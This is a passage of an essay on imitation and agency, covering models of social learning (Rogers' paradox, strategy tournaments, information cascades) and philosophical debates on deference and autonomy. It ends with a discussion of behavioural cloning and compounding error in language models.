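A rare copier does well because she gets fresh information without having to gather it herself. Copying therefore spreads, but the information gets older as more copiers copy other copiers. The spread stops when 74% copy and everyone averages 7, exactly what everyone earned before anyone copied. This result is called Rogers' paradox because people had assumed that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, it must make those who have it better off on average.

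The model also gives a limit on how fast the world can change before copying stops being useful. A single copier among learners averages 10(1 − u), so copying does better than the learners' 7 only if u is below 0.3, and even then it benefits some people but not everyone. *Social learning and memory* describes the greater usefulness of social learning in fairly stable environments as one of the most consistent results in this research, though it depends on assumptions about what individuals can learn and remember.

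Rogers concluded that if culture benefits people, it must do so through some feature that his model lacks. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* finds that the paradox persists even when the model includes several age classes. Culture can raise average fitness only by reducing the fitness lost to individual learning or by making that learning more accurate. The paper also describes a more promising strategy from earlier work by Magnus Enquist and colleagues, *critical social learning*, in which an individual copies first and learns directly only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

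In the snerdwumps' world, suppose that everyone does this and can spot a wrong behaviour before acting on it. The whole previous generation will then have ended up behaving correctly. A disturbance makes their behaviour wrong with probability 0.1 × ½ = 0.05, and only then does anyone need to learn, which reduces their payoff from 10 to 7. The average payoff rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85. In practice, checking would lower this average, but even a reduction of 2.8 would leave everyone better off than under Rogers' mixture. A farmer who copies by presumption, and stops when she learns that her neighbours have misread the calendar, does much the same.

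### A tournament of learning strategies

Rogers' copiers copy someone at random and never check the results, but people can be more selective. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) held a computer tournament to find out how best to combine copying with learning for oneself. It offered a €10,000 prize and received 104 entries. Each entry was a strategy for simulated individuals in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and each payoff had a fixed chance of changing between rounds.

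An individual could make one of three moves per round:

- *Innovate*: learn a random new behaviour and its exact payoff.
- *Observe*: learn a behaviour that somebody else is performing, with a risk of mistaking the behaviour or its payoff.
- *Exploit*: perform a behaviour she knows and collect its payoff.

Every move took one round, so copying was no faster than innovating. Individuals died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, who normally inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together under a range of conditions.

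The winner, *discountmachine*, and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by observing. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues had not expected this, since earlier models predicted that the best strategies would mix copying with innovation. Copying succeeded even though 53% of the observing moves in the first stage taught the observer nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. When the organisers altered discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. In contests between the two versions, the innovator established itself only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

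Copying succeeded because other individuals had already filtered the behaviours by usually performing the best one they knew. Payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so if the average payoff is 10, innovating yields 10 on average, the best of two random behaviours averages 10 × (1 + ½) = 15, and the best of three averages 10 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 18.3. Copying an individual who knows three behaviours therefore yields nearly twice as much on average as innovating. When the organisers removed the filtering from the simulation, copiers did badly.

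### What this does to Raemon's argument

The tournament is evidence against the idea that a changing environment is enough to require working things out from scratch. Payoffs changed constantly, yet the most successful strategies got nearly all their information from others. The tournament also casts doubt on the argument from competition, because copiers took over populations that included innovators, even though a copier normally can't learn a better behaviour than those others are already performing.

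But discountmachine was far from thoughtless. Successful strategies spent little time learning, and did it mainly when payoffs had dropped, which suggested that something had changed. Discountmachine also gave less weight to old information. If it had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, it estimated the current payoff as

w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where m is the average payoff of all behaviours and p is its estimate of how often payoffs change. For a payoff of 30 learned ten rounds ago, with m = 10, the estimate is 22 if p = 0.05 and only 12 if p = 0.2. The winning strategy further discounted information that came from copying when payoffs changed often. Its designers, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, had thought hard about when to copy and how long to trust the result. They had made a second-order decision, and the simulated individuals carried it out. A person who copies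 her neighbours and doesn't "think too hard about it" would lack most of what made the strategy good.

The copiers also depended on others. When everyone in a population used the same strategy, the strategies that had done best in the tournament tended to produce the lowest average payoffs. Populations of pure copiers got new behaviours only when a failed attempt to copy produced something nobody was doing, and without such mistakes they couldn't keep their payoffs high. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues call the effect of these strategies parasitic. It resembles Rogers' paradox in that a strategy can spread without making the population better off.

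Several of Raemon's situations never arose. Each behaviour had the same payoff for everyone, so nothing corresponded to the wet fields. Nobody's payoff depended on what others did, and individuals couldn't recognise one another, so coordination and trust played no part. The list of behaviours was fixed, and there was always someone to watch once others had begun to act.

Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, report a later tournament with a fourth move, *refine*, which raised the payoff of a known behaviour by a step. Anyone who copied the behaviour got the improvements too. About ten refinements raised a behaviour's payoff above that of the best unrefined one. There were 51 entries, and Cownden and Lillicrap won again.

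Refining usually didn't benefit the individual who did it, even though everyone's payoffs rose as refined behaviours spread. While the population was still improving its behaviours, the best entries refined only under certain conditions. Once the behaviours were highly refined, simple copying did well. This fits Raemon's concession that custom can be the better guide where a craft is well established, and adds a reason, which is that other people have already done the work of improving it. The results also support his claim that the benefits of departing from common wisdom may arrive late, though in the tournament they often went to someone else.

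### Information cascades

Rogers' copiers fail when their information is old. Copying can also go wrong when everyone has fresh information and reasons well. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* compares this to a herd of wildebeest that stampedes because one animal was jumpy.

Suppose a trader brings two new beans, A and B, to a village. One suits the valley, and at first each is equally likely to be the one. Every villager sprouts a few of each on her windowsill, and this private trial points to the better bean two times in three. The villagers then buy in turn. They see what earlier buyers chose but not their trial results, and nobody sees a harvest until everyone has bought.

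The first buyer follows her own trial. If the second buyer's trial agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced, and we can suppose he follows his own trial. Either way, each buyer's choice reveals the result of their own trial.

Now suppose that both chose A and the third buyer's trial points to B. Each of the two trials for A doubles the odds in its favour, and her own trial halves them:

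2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 for A.

She should buy A despite her trial. But she would also have bought A if her trial had favored it, so the fourth buyer learns nothing about her trial from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he also buys A, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

| First two trials | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone buys the better bean |
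| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone buys the worse bean |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The evidence cancels, and the third buyer starts afresh |

Since the process starts again whenever the two disagree, the probability that a cascade settles on the worse bean is

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

If the second buyer instead tossed a coin whenever his trial conflicted with the first buyer's choice, an early mistake would spread more easily and the cascade would be wrong two times in seven.

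Copying still helps the individual buyer, who is right four times in five when she joins a cascade and only two times in three when she relies on her own trial. But the village wastes most of its information. Eleven villagers who compared their trials and went with the majority would have been right 88% of the time, and 101 would almost never have been wrong. In a cascade, a hundred people buying A provide no more evidence than the two whose agreement started it. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* traces the general problem to the loss of independence. A crowd's opinion is accurate because people formed their views separately, and they stop doing so once they rely on the crowd. In the paper's model, people benefit from listening to those with original opinions.

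Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, stronger evidence can end it. Without the newcomer's own trial, the odds in favour of A are only 4 to 1. A botanist whose tests are right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1 for her result, so she should buy B if her test favours it. If the others know how good her tests are, they should follow her.

### Do people copy too much or too little?

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this situation in a 1997 laboratory experiment. Participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each saw one private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed regularly, and some were wrong because misleading early draws had set them off.

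People can fall into cascades without copying too much overall. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker pooled the data from 13 experiments of this type and calculated which choice would have paid best in each situation, given how the earlier participants had actually behaved. When people should have followed others against their own information, they earned 53% of what they could have, scarcely more than by choosing at random. The average participant went against her own information only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

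The third bean buyer faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so she might go either way. If she sticks to her own trial, she will be wrong more often, but later buyers may learn something from her choice. The reluctance to copy others that Weizsäcker found can therefore help later buyers even when it is a mistake for the person who has it.

Laboratory guessing games leave out much of what people can learn about those they copy. In another experiment, *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, participants could see how well the demonstrators had scored, and mostly copied the best. In the first round, British participants who copied more scored higher relative to their best demonstrator. This is a correlation, and better players may have been quicker to see the advantages of copying.

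People may learn their rules for copying. Researchers have catalogued at least 26 strategies, including copying the majority and copying the successful, and often model them as separate rules for particular situations. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a single, general process of learning from reward can explain key parts of the list. On this account, someone who has done well by following successful people will follow them more. If so, she may copy sensibly where she learned to do it but badly where success is mostly luck. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* reports that people differ consistently in how much they rely on others, and credits the growth of shared knowledge to those who can switch between copying and innovating.

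A deliberate rule might help someone who tends to trust herself too much. The bean buyer could decide in advance to follow any two neighbours who agree, whatever the result of her own trial. She would then be right four times in five in those cases, provided the two neighbours decided independently.

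## Whether a deliberate decision to imitate is agency

A bean buyer who decides in advance to follow any two neighbours who agree makes one decision, and it settles purchases that she never weighs up. The woman in the village has done the same with nearly everything. Raemon counted someone like her as a deliberate agent, but he didn't argue that the one decision was enough. An argument for his view can use three premises:

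- *Choice*: someone who chooses a policy in the light of her goals exercises agency.
- *Transfer*: what she then does under the policy has the same standing as the choice, as long as she keeps control of the policy.
- *Control*: the woman keeps control of her policy of copying.

If all three are true, she exercises agency whenever she copies. Without Transfer, it follows only that she acted as an agent on the evening she decided, which leaves open whether she has done so since. Everyday cases make Transfer plausible. For example, a tenant who sets up a standing order pays her rent on the first of every month, even if she is asleep at the time. The payments are hers because she arranged them for a purpose and can cancel them.

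"Agency" can mean behaviour that is goal-directed, deliberate, robust or autonomous, and a premise may hold for one of these and fail for another.

### What supports the argument

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, describes a decision much like hers. He meant to examine all his opinions from the beginning, and compared himself to a man who needs somewhere to live while he rebuilds his house. He therefore adopted a provisional code, whose first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion he grew up with, and in everything else follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him.

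He had thought about how to copy well. He watched what people did more than what they said, because few people say exactly what they believe and many do not know what they believe. He accepted that people in Persia or China might be just as sensible, but he had to live among his own neighbours, so he followed them. Where respected opinions differed, he chose the moderate one, partly to limit how wrong he could be. If sensible neighbours plant in the first, second or third week of May, and one of those weeks is right, someone who plants in the second week is at most one week off, while someone who plants in the first or third might be two weeks off.

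Descartes clearly chose his policy of copying others to serve a goal, which was to act without hesitation while he reserved judgement. He also kept control of the policy by avoiding promises that would limit his freedom, since he hoped to improve his judgement and did not want to be bound to something after it had stopped being good. He adds that he could not have been content with other people's opinions if he had not planned to examine them himself once he was qualified. The woman in the village has no such plan. His example therefore supports the argument only for people who treat their copying as open to review, even if the review is a long way off, as it was for Descartes, who took nine years to begin looking for the principles of a more certain philosophy.

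Joseph Raz, whose idea of an exclusionary reason Ferrero used to explain plans, gives a general account of when it makes sense to defer to someone. According to his *normal justification thesis*, we usually show that A has authority over B by showing that B would comply better with the reasons she already has if she accepted A's directives as binding than if she tried to act on those reasons directly. The directives then replace B's own assessment of the reasons rather than adding to it.

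The bean buyers show why the replacement matters. A cascade is right more often than a buyer's own trial, but if she followed the other buyers only when her trial gave the same answer, she would always make the choice she would have made without them. To gain anything from the others, she has to follow them even when she disagrees. Raz adds a second condition, that getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself. Planting dates plainly meet this condition, but the choice of a husband may not, even if the neighbours would choose better.

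In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. If Hanna always plants at the right time, the woman would be wise to follow her, but this doesn't give Hanna a right to tell her when to plant. The woman can accept this objection, because she only needs it to be wise to follow Hanna. Raz's account still shows that a person can act on her own reasons by letting somebody else decide what to do.

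Ferrero argues that a person who keeps to a past decision can govern herself while relying on her past self as an expert. If so, the copier doesn't fail to govern herself merely because she isn't deliberating when she plants. She too is carrying out her own decision, and the neighbours only supply the date. But the cases differ, because the woman who moved house in June had inspected that house in March, whereas the copier agreed to planting dates that nobody had yet chosen.

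### Can she copy the decision to copy?

An opponent of Choice can object that the woman's decision to adopt the policy, which was supposed to make her an agent, may itself have been copied. For example, newcomers to the village may always have copied their neighbours, and she may have decided to copy hers because the other newcomers did.

Wieland's *The Abnegated Self* raises this problem in a general form. On Wieland's account, a strong self fits together with the person's reasons and desires and continues over time. The person endorses it on reflection, and other people engage with it. But someone could appear to meet all these conditions and still have taken everything from another person, B. She might want whatever B wants, and treat B's reasons for wanting it as her own because they are B's. Her desires and her higher-order attitudes would agree perfectly, but both would come from B.

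In *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, O'Shea discusses Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's argument that higher-order desires may be mere hang-ups or the products of conditioning. Their argument builds on objections to Frankfurt like Watson's. In O'Shea's example, someone wants to act on her desire to become a missionary, but that higher-order desire may come from a whim, muddled thinking or pressure from a religious community.

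These arguments show that a person's endorsement proves little if it has the same source as the desire she endorses, but not that she can never make her own choice about an idea she got from others. A woman who starts a compost heap on her sister's advice has still chosen to do it if she wanted better soil and would have ignored the advice had she thought it useless. Imitation is a choice as long as the person adopted her policy of copying in light of her goals.

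Copying can't supply all of those goals. Suppose she copies how her neighbours decide as well as what they do. She must then think for herself if they work out their planting dates carefully, go on copying if they copy one another, and toss a coin if they all toss coins. The policy doesn't help her tell whether any of these methods suits her. To judge that, she needs at least one goal, such as a decent harvest, that she would keep even if her neighbours gave it up. With such a goal she can satisfy Choice, wherever the idea of copying came from. If she took every goal from her neighbours, and approved of each only because they did, she would be like the person who wants whatever B wants, and the premise would not apply to her.

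### Choosing a life with less autonomy

Even if the woman's decision to copy was her own, her later acts may not be. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett (2023) points out that someone high on hallucinogenic drugs can't validly consent to anything, even if she chose freely to take them. That case doesn't refute Transfer, because the drug also takes away her control, but Garnett's main cases are harder to dismiss.

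Garnett discusses a soldier who has always dreamt of serving her country. She enlists freely during a war and then has to obey orders, under threat of being shot if she deserts. Garnett says she has *second-order autonomy*, because she chose this life, but lacks *first-order autonomy*, because within it she is subject to other people's will. He takes these terms from the philosopher Clare Chambers, and they refer to levels of choice, not Frankfurt's levels of desire.

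The soldier can't leave, so she too has lost some control, but another of Garnett's characters could change his mind at any time. This young man dreams of being an architect until his father tells him to take over the family farm. He complies because he believes that children should defer to their parents. He never decides that this was a mistake, but he often thinks about the life he would have had. Garnett compares him to a novelist who builds her book on somebody else's plot. She chose the plot and has the final say, but she is less fully the book's author than if she had devised the plot herself. In the same way, the young man chose to obey his father, but his life is partly "ghost-written".

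If Garnett is right, Transfer is false for autonomy. The young man chose freely to defer and remains free to stop, yet his choice of career is less autonomous than his choice to defer. His case is not a counterexample to Transfer for the weaker kinds of agency, because he runs the farm to do as his father wishes and has thought about why.

### The Deferential Wife

Much of the debate about deference concerns the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to another city for his career. She tends not to form values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. Many people feel that she lacks autonomy, but they disagree about why, or whether the feeling is right. To isolate the problem, Garnett assumes that nobody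 threatens her and that she has acceptable alternatives. He grants that this is unrealistic, since many women enter unequal marriages because social norms leave them no better option.

On *procedural* views, autonomy depends on how a person came to hold her values and how she relates to them, not on what the values are. Gerald Dworkin, for example, treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order values. On his view, someone who wants to live under the discipline of an army or a monastery isn't less autonomous for that reason alone. If the wife has reflected on her marriage and endorsed it, she is autonomous on such views. Garnett thinks procedural theorists can't avoid this result, because people can identify with almost any value and learn deferential values in the same ways as others. The wife's attitudes therefore need not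 differ from anyone else's in structure or history.

On *content-based* views, a person's values can themselves keep her from governing herself. Natalie Stoljar defends a view of this kind, as does Paul Benson in an early paper. The wife may have false beliefs about what women owe to men, and so fail to respond to the reasons she really has. Garnett objects that responding to reasons is a different matter from self-government. A country that governs itself badly still governs itself, and someone who thinks she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow may be governing herself today. O'Shea tries to connect the two by arguing that a person without the capacity to respond to reasons is at the mercy of whatever desires she happens to have, and so doesn't govern herself. This is a good reason to require the capacity, but the wife may have it and still reach the wrong conclusion about her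 marriage.

Benson later adopted a weaker requirement. In Benson, Christman and colleagues' *Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera* (2011), he calls his view "weakly substantive". It requires an autonomous person to regard herself as competent and worthy to answer for what she does, but not as everyone's equal.

Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, also connects autonomy with answering to others, but does not require any particular opinion of oneself. Her condition is answerability, which means that the autonomous person holds herself to the expectation that she will respond when others properly ask her to justify her commitments. Skill in argument isn't enough, because a deeply deferential person may have that skill and feel no need to use it on her own behalf. Nor does she have to defend how she lives successfully, as long as she is open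 to finding that she can't. For Westlund, deference undermines a deferential wife's autonomy when it goes so deep that she hears every challenge as addressed through her to her husband. If she takes the challenge as hers to meet, she may be autonomous even though she defers.

Benson replies that this standard is not neutral, because people disagree about when one person owes another a justification. Westlund answers that a person can meet the standard without believing in it, since she only has to function as it describes. Another critic, James Rocha, finds it strange to call someone autonomous when an outside process has warped her values. Westlund accepts that such a process may harm her, but thinks it no longer controls her once she holds herself answerable for the commitments it produced. If other newcomers gave a woman the idea of copying, she could make the same reply.

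Garnett locates the problem in the relation between wife and husband. He defines *practical deference* as a disposition to treat another person's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about. The wife invites certain guests because her husband wants them there, and she would have just as strong a reason to invite others if he wanted them instead. Similarly, a robber's victim has a strong reason to hand over her money, and she would have an equally strong reason to stand on one leg if he told her to do that instead. The wife treats her husband's wishes as the victim has to treat the robber's, but without any threat. In this sense he rules her, although she could stop deferring.

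This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of deference, which covers deferring to someone's judgement as well as to their wishes. To separate the two, Garnett imagines a patient who discovers that her doctor has a grudge against her. The doctor wants her to take medicine X because it will harm her, but judges that medicine Y would be best for her. If the patient defers to the doctor's expertise, she takes Y. Love also differs from practical deference. A loving daughter may refuse to let her elderly father move in, even though he wants to, if a care home would look after him better. A wife who put her husband's interests far above her own might suffer an injustice if he did nothing in return, but Garnett doesn't think her devotion would reduce her autonomy.

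He therefore concludes that the Deferential Wife has second-order autonomy but lacks first-order autonomy. She is more autonomous than someone who acts under coercion, and less autonomous than someone who acts for reasons other than another's wishes. Against Westlund, he points out that some deferential people are perfectly clear about what they are doing. He thinks their problem is subjection to another's will, since it can't be a failure to justify themselves.

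Garnett's account explains better than the others why the wife seems both to direct her life and not to. It is most persuasive when the husband uses his position. If he doesn't know how much weight she gives his wishes, and would be embarrassed to find out, it is less natural to say that he rules her, even though her attitude is the same.

### Neighbours who demand nothing

The village neighbours are even further from ruling anyone. Garnett does not discuss imitation, so what his account implies about copying the neighbours is an inference from his definition and examples.

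We can separate the neighbours' behaviour from their wishes, as he separated the doctor's wishes from her judgement. Suppose the neighbours plant on 1 May but want the woman to plant later, so that her beans don't reach the market with theirs. If she deferred to their wishes, she would plant later, but if she copies them, she plants on 1 May. She may plant whenever they do, just as the wife does whatever her husband wants, but she treats the neighbours' choice as evidence of when to plant and gives no weight to what they want from her. She therefore does not have a disposition of practical deference.

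Another villager might fit Garnett's definition, which allows the other party to be any member of a certain class, such as one's elders or neighbours. If she buys the usual make of car because people in the village would like her to, and that is reason enough for her, the definition applies even though nobody has asked her to do anything.

Other people only seem to follow. Garnett imagines a woman who has always wanted a grand, conservative way of life and marries a man who wants a wife to live that way. She does everything he wishes, but if he proposed a new life in a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. Similarly, someone might choose a village because its people already lived as she wanted to live, and she would then do as they do without copying them.

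The case becomes less clear if a neighbour finds out that the woman copies him. He could plant early to make her plant early, much as an opponent can exploit an imitator in a game. She would then do what he wanted without treating his wish as a reason. This looks like rule from outside, but Garnett's definition doesn't cover it, because the definition concerns her attitudes and not his power over her.

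His comparison with the novelist covers more cases than his definition does. A novelist who takes her plot from a long-dead author has not devised it herself, even though that author wants nothing from her. By this reasoning, the woman is less fully the author of her life in the matters she copies, even though nobody rules her. She loses more by copying a decision that may shape her life, such as where her children go to school, than by copying the date she sows beans.

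Wieland's account also includes people who willingly give themselves up to an idea or to God, some of them without another person controlling them. But Wieland is concerned with people who hand over their reasons and desires as well as their actions, while the woman in the village hands over only the choice of what to do and keeps her reason for copying. If she would stop copying when it no longer served her, her copying also differs from the deference that Westlund described in her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), which consists in giving another's will *unconditional* authority.

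### Judgement without practice

Whether she would stop depends on Control. Mill gives the best reason to doubt that she would in *On Liberty* (1859), although he accepts that customs are evidence of what other people have learned from experience. He warns that their experience may be too narrow, or that they may have misread it. A custom may also suit ordinary circumstances but not one's own, as a planting date may suit every field except a wet one. Mill objects even to following a good custom that fits, if one follows it merely because it is the custom. Someone who does this "makes no choice" and does not exercise her perception or judgement, which Mill thinks improve only with use, as muscles do.

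Taken literally, that sentence is false of the woman, because she chose to follow custom. But the comparison with muscles raises a serious difficulty for Control. To keep control of her policy, she has to recognise when it is failing her, which takes the kind of judgement she has stopped using. After ten years of planting when others plant, she may still be just as free to stop, but she may find it much harder to see why she should.

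Mill says that people use these faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, so the danger depends on how much she copies and what she does with the time she saves. Descartes, for example, followed custom and spent his effort on mathematics and philosophy. If the woman is busy running a clinic, she exercises her judgement a great deal, though perhaps not on growing beans. Comparing her harvests from year to year would exercise it too, and Mill himself thinks it better to follow custom intelligently than mechanically. How quickly unused judgement fades is an empirical question, and Mill offers only an analogy with muscles.

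Mill also objects to imitation because of what it does to the worth of a life, which is separate from his complaint about control. He accepts that a person might follow a good path without using her own judgement, but asks what her "comparative worth as a human being" would be. Someone who lets others choose her plan of life, he writes, needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. If Mill is right, someone who has decided to imitate others has a reason to copy less, but it doesn't follow that she isn't an agent.

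*In Defense of Anarchism* (Wolff, 1970) sets a stricter standard. Wolff thinks that everyone with free will and reason has a duty to take responsibility for what they do, which involves gaining knowledge, examining motives, predicting results and criticising principles. An autonomous person may do what someone tells her, but not because he has told her to. She may learn about her moral obligations from others by following their arguments, as mathematicians do, but not by believing claims she can't check, as we believe an explorer's reports. Saying that she will accept the consequences doesn't release her from the duty to reflect.

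The woman doesn't look into her neighbours' reasons, so by this standard she gives up some of her autonomy, and taking the blame for a poor harvest would not restore it. But Wolff is writing about moral decisions and obedience to commands, and her neighbours aren't commanding her to do anything. A planting date is more like the explorer's report of a coastline than a moral principle. If relying on others for such facts forfeited autonomy, nobody would have any. His standard has more force when copying has moral consequences. If the neighbours refuse to speak to a family, and the woman does the same because she assumes they have their reasons, she can't pass the responsibility to them. Huckleberry Finn adopted his town's views about property in this way.

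The objections from Mill and Wolff show that control requires more than the power to stop. A person must also be disposed to notice when she has reason to stop. Raemon's one-sentence example doesn't show whether his copier has this disposition, and it may vary from one copier to another.

### Four copiers

Suppose that four women once made the same decision, to plant whenever their neighbours do, and that their situations now differ:

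- Ada keeps an eye on her harvests and would stop copying if they became poor.
- Berta remembers that she decided to copy, but not why, and no longer checks the results.
- Clara signed a contract with a firm that plants her field whenever the neighbours plant theirs. She can never cancel it.
- Dora has come to value doing as others do for its own sake.

In an ordinary year, nobody could tell the four fields apart. But if building work upstream made all four wetter than the neighbours' fields, planting when the neighbours do would ruin the crop. This scenario is a version of the causal adaptation test, which checks whether behaviour would change if it had different effects. The table also shows whether each woman could revoke her policy and whether she is answerable for it.

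| Copier | Would she change if the crop failed? | Could she stop? | Is she answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Berta | Only if something made her think about the policy | Yes | Possibly |
| Clara | She would want to, but couldn't | No | Possibly |
| Dora | No | Yes | Possibly |

Berta resembles the people Mill worries about, who keep up a practice after forgetting what it was for. She adjusts her planting to her neighbours' dates but not to her own harvests. Like the thermostat, her copying is goal-directed only when considered together with the process that produced it. When she was younger, she chose to copy for a purpose and would have chosen differently if copying hadn't worked.

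Berta can forget her reason and still be answerable for her policy. Suppose a visitor asks why she plants so early. If she says that she must have had a reason once and should check whether it still holds, she was answerable all along and merely "unchallenged", to use Westlund's word. Westlund thinks most people hold some of their deepest values this way. If Berta instead sees nothing to discuss, because this is simply when people plant, she is not answerable for the policy.

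Clara's case shows that someone can be answerable for a decision she can no longer revoke. She may know exactly why she signed the contract, and admit to anyone who asks that she made a mistake, but her answer no longer affects what happens in the field. Descartes would have refused to sign. He called it a grave sin against good sense to bind himself to something merely because he approved of it at the time. Binding oneself isn't always foolish, but Odysseus did it to guard against a particular temptation he could foresee, while Clara has protected her policy against everything she might later learn.

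Dora keeps copying her neighbours when the crop fails because she was not copying them for the sake of the crop. A different experiment would reveal her goal. If she learned that someone had deceived her about when the neighbours planted, she would change her date to match theirs. Her answerability depends on how she responds to a challenge. She might explain that she likes to belong, and think again if a friend asked whether belonging required her to lose her beans. Or she might tell the friend to ask the neighbours. Garnett imagines the Deferential Wife giving a similar reply, "ask my husband", when researchers invite her to join a complex medical study. They would then have grounds to doubt that she could validly consent.

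### Which kinds of agency the copiers have

Ada, Berta and Dora still have to get their seed and prepare the ground in time, and these acts are goal-directed whoever sets the date. The copying itself is also goal-directed for Ada, who wants a harvest, and for Dora, who wants to match the person she copies. For Berta and Clara, it is goal-directed only if we count the decision that started it as part of the copying.

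Ada chose her way of deciding and still endorses it, and she has a goal of her own, so the argument from Choice, Transfer and Control succeeds for her. It also succeeds for Dora if she has thought about her attachment to conformity and endorses it, but not if she merely drifted into it. Berta and Clara each made a deliberate decision, but Clara has since lost control of her policy and Berta has stopped exercising control over hers, so their earlier decisions don't make what happens in their fields now an exercise of agency. Raemon's copier, who also decides not to think too hard, may begin like Ada and in time become like Berta.

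None of the four is *robust* simply because she copies. Ada has the best chance of coping with the wet field, but she can't work out when to plant just from noticing that her crop has failed. She also needs some knowledge of her own or a better person to copy. Berta will probably react late, and Clara can't react at all. As long as Dora has neighbours, she can keep matching them in almost any conditions, so she is robust with respect to that goal, though she may go hungry.

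Ada meets the requirement for autonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) because she copies for her own reasons and motives. She gives up some authorship, in Garnett's sense, but only over planting dates. If she also copied her career, her faith and her friendships, she would give up much more, however carefully she monitored the results. Clara exercised her autonomy when she signed the contract, but she now has none over her field. Whether Berta is autonomous depends on whether she would treat the visitor's question as hers to answer.

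The theories disagree about Dora much as they do about the Deferential Wife. For Dworkin, she can be autonomous if she endorses her love of conformity on reflection, while a content-based theorist would ask whether conformity deserves the value she gives it. Westlund would ask how she responds when challenged. If the inference from Garnett's definition is right, nobody rules Dora unless she treats her neighbours' wishes as reasons, but the more of her life she copies, the less of it she has authored herself.

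## AI systems trained by imitation

Ada, Berta, Clara and Dora all decided to copy their neighbours, whatever happened to that decision later, but a language model never decided to imitate anyone. Its designers chose to train it by imitation before any system existed that could have made the choice.

The basic method is *behavioural cloning*. Designers record the situations an expert faced and what the expert did in each, and then adjust a policy until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. In the version that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse, the best policy π is the one that minimises

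Σ log (1 / π(a | x)),

where the sum runs over every recorded situation x and the action a that the expert took in it. A policy that gives a recorded action a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.9 adds only 0.11. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the experts are all the people who wrote the text.

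Designers choose imitation because it is often easy to demonstrate a task, such as grasping an object, but hard to write a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Their reasons differ from those of the woman in the village, who copied because she was busy and wanted a decent harvest. The premise called Choice therefore applies to the designers, who picked imitation to serve their own goals. The system they train is more like the thermostat, which gets its goal-directedness from the process that made it.

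Current language models are not pure imitators, because after the imitation stage developers train them further by *reinforcement learning*, which makes an output more likely if it earns a reward. The reward may depend on people's ratings, or on whether a long chain of reasoning ends in the correct answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes language models before this stage as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Unlike imitation, which adjusts a model to match what people wrote, whatever came of it, reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the results of its own outputs.

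### Why long tasks are harder to copy

Suppose a system trained on recordings of an expert driver drifts a little towards the verge. The expert never drove there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and another mistake becomes more likely. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that ordinary supervised learning assumes a system will meet the same kind of cases in use as in training, but an imitator's own actions help determine which cases it meets. They showed that errors can therefore compound, and derived an upper bound on the imitator's loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

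To see where the square comes from, suppose the cloned driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back on. It will spend an average of about 5 steps off the road on a 100-step trip and about 19 on a 200-step trip. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the average because the driver has more chances to leave the road and, when it does, more steps left on average.

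To address this problem, Ross and Bagnell trained the learner over several rounds of interaction, gradually shifting control from the expert's policy to the learned one. They reported better results in a racing game and in *Mario Bros*. In a later method, DAgger, the learner acts and the expert specifies what to do in each situation the learner encounters. A villager does something similar if she asks her neighbour about her own wet field instead of only watching him plant his dry one.

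Foster and colleagues show that the loss does not have to grow with the square of the trip's length. The calculation above keeps the risk per step fixed at 1 in 1,000, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. If the same rule applies at every step, the chance of departing from the expert anywhere on the trip depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. That chance is about 10% for the 100-step trip. If it is also 10% for the 200-step trip, the risk per step is only about 1 in 2,000, and the average loss is about 10 steps, twice the loss on the 100-step trip.

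For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, their result is

loss ≤ 8R log(2N/δ) / n.

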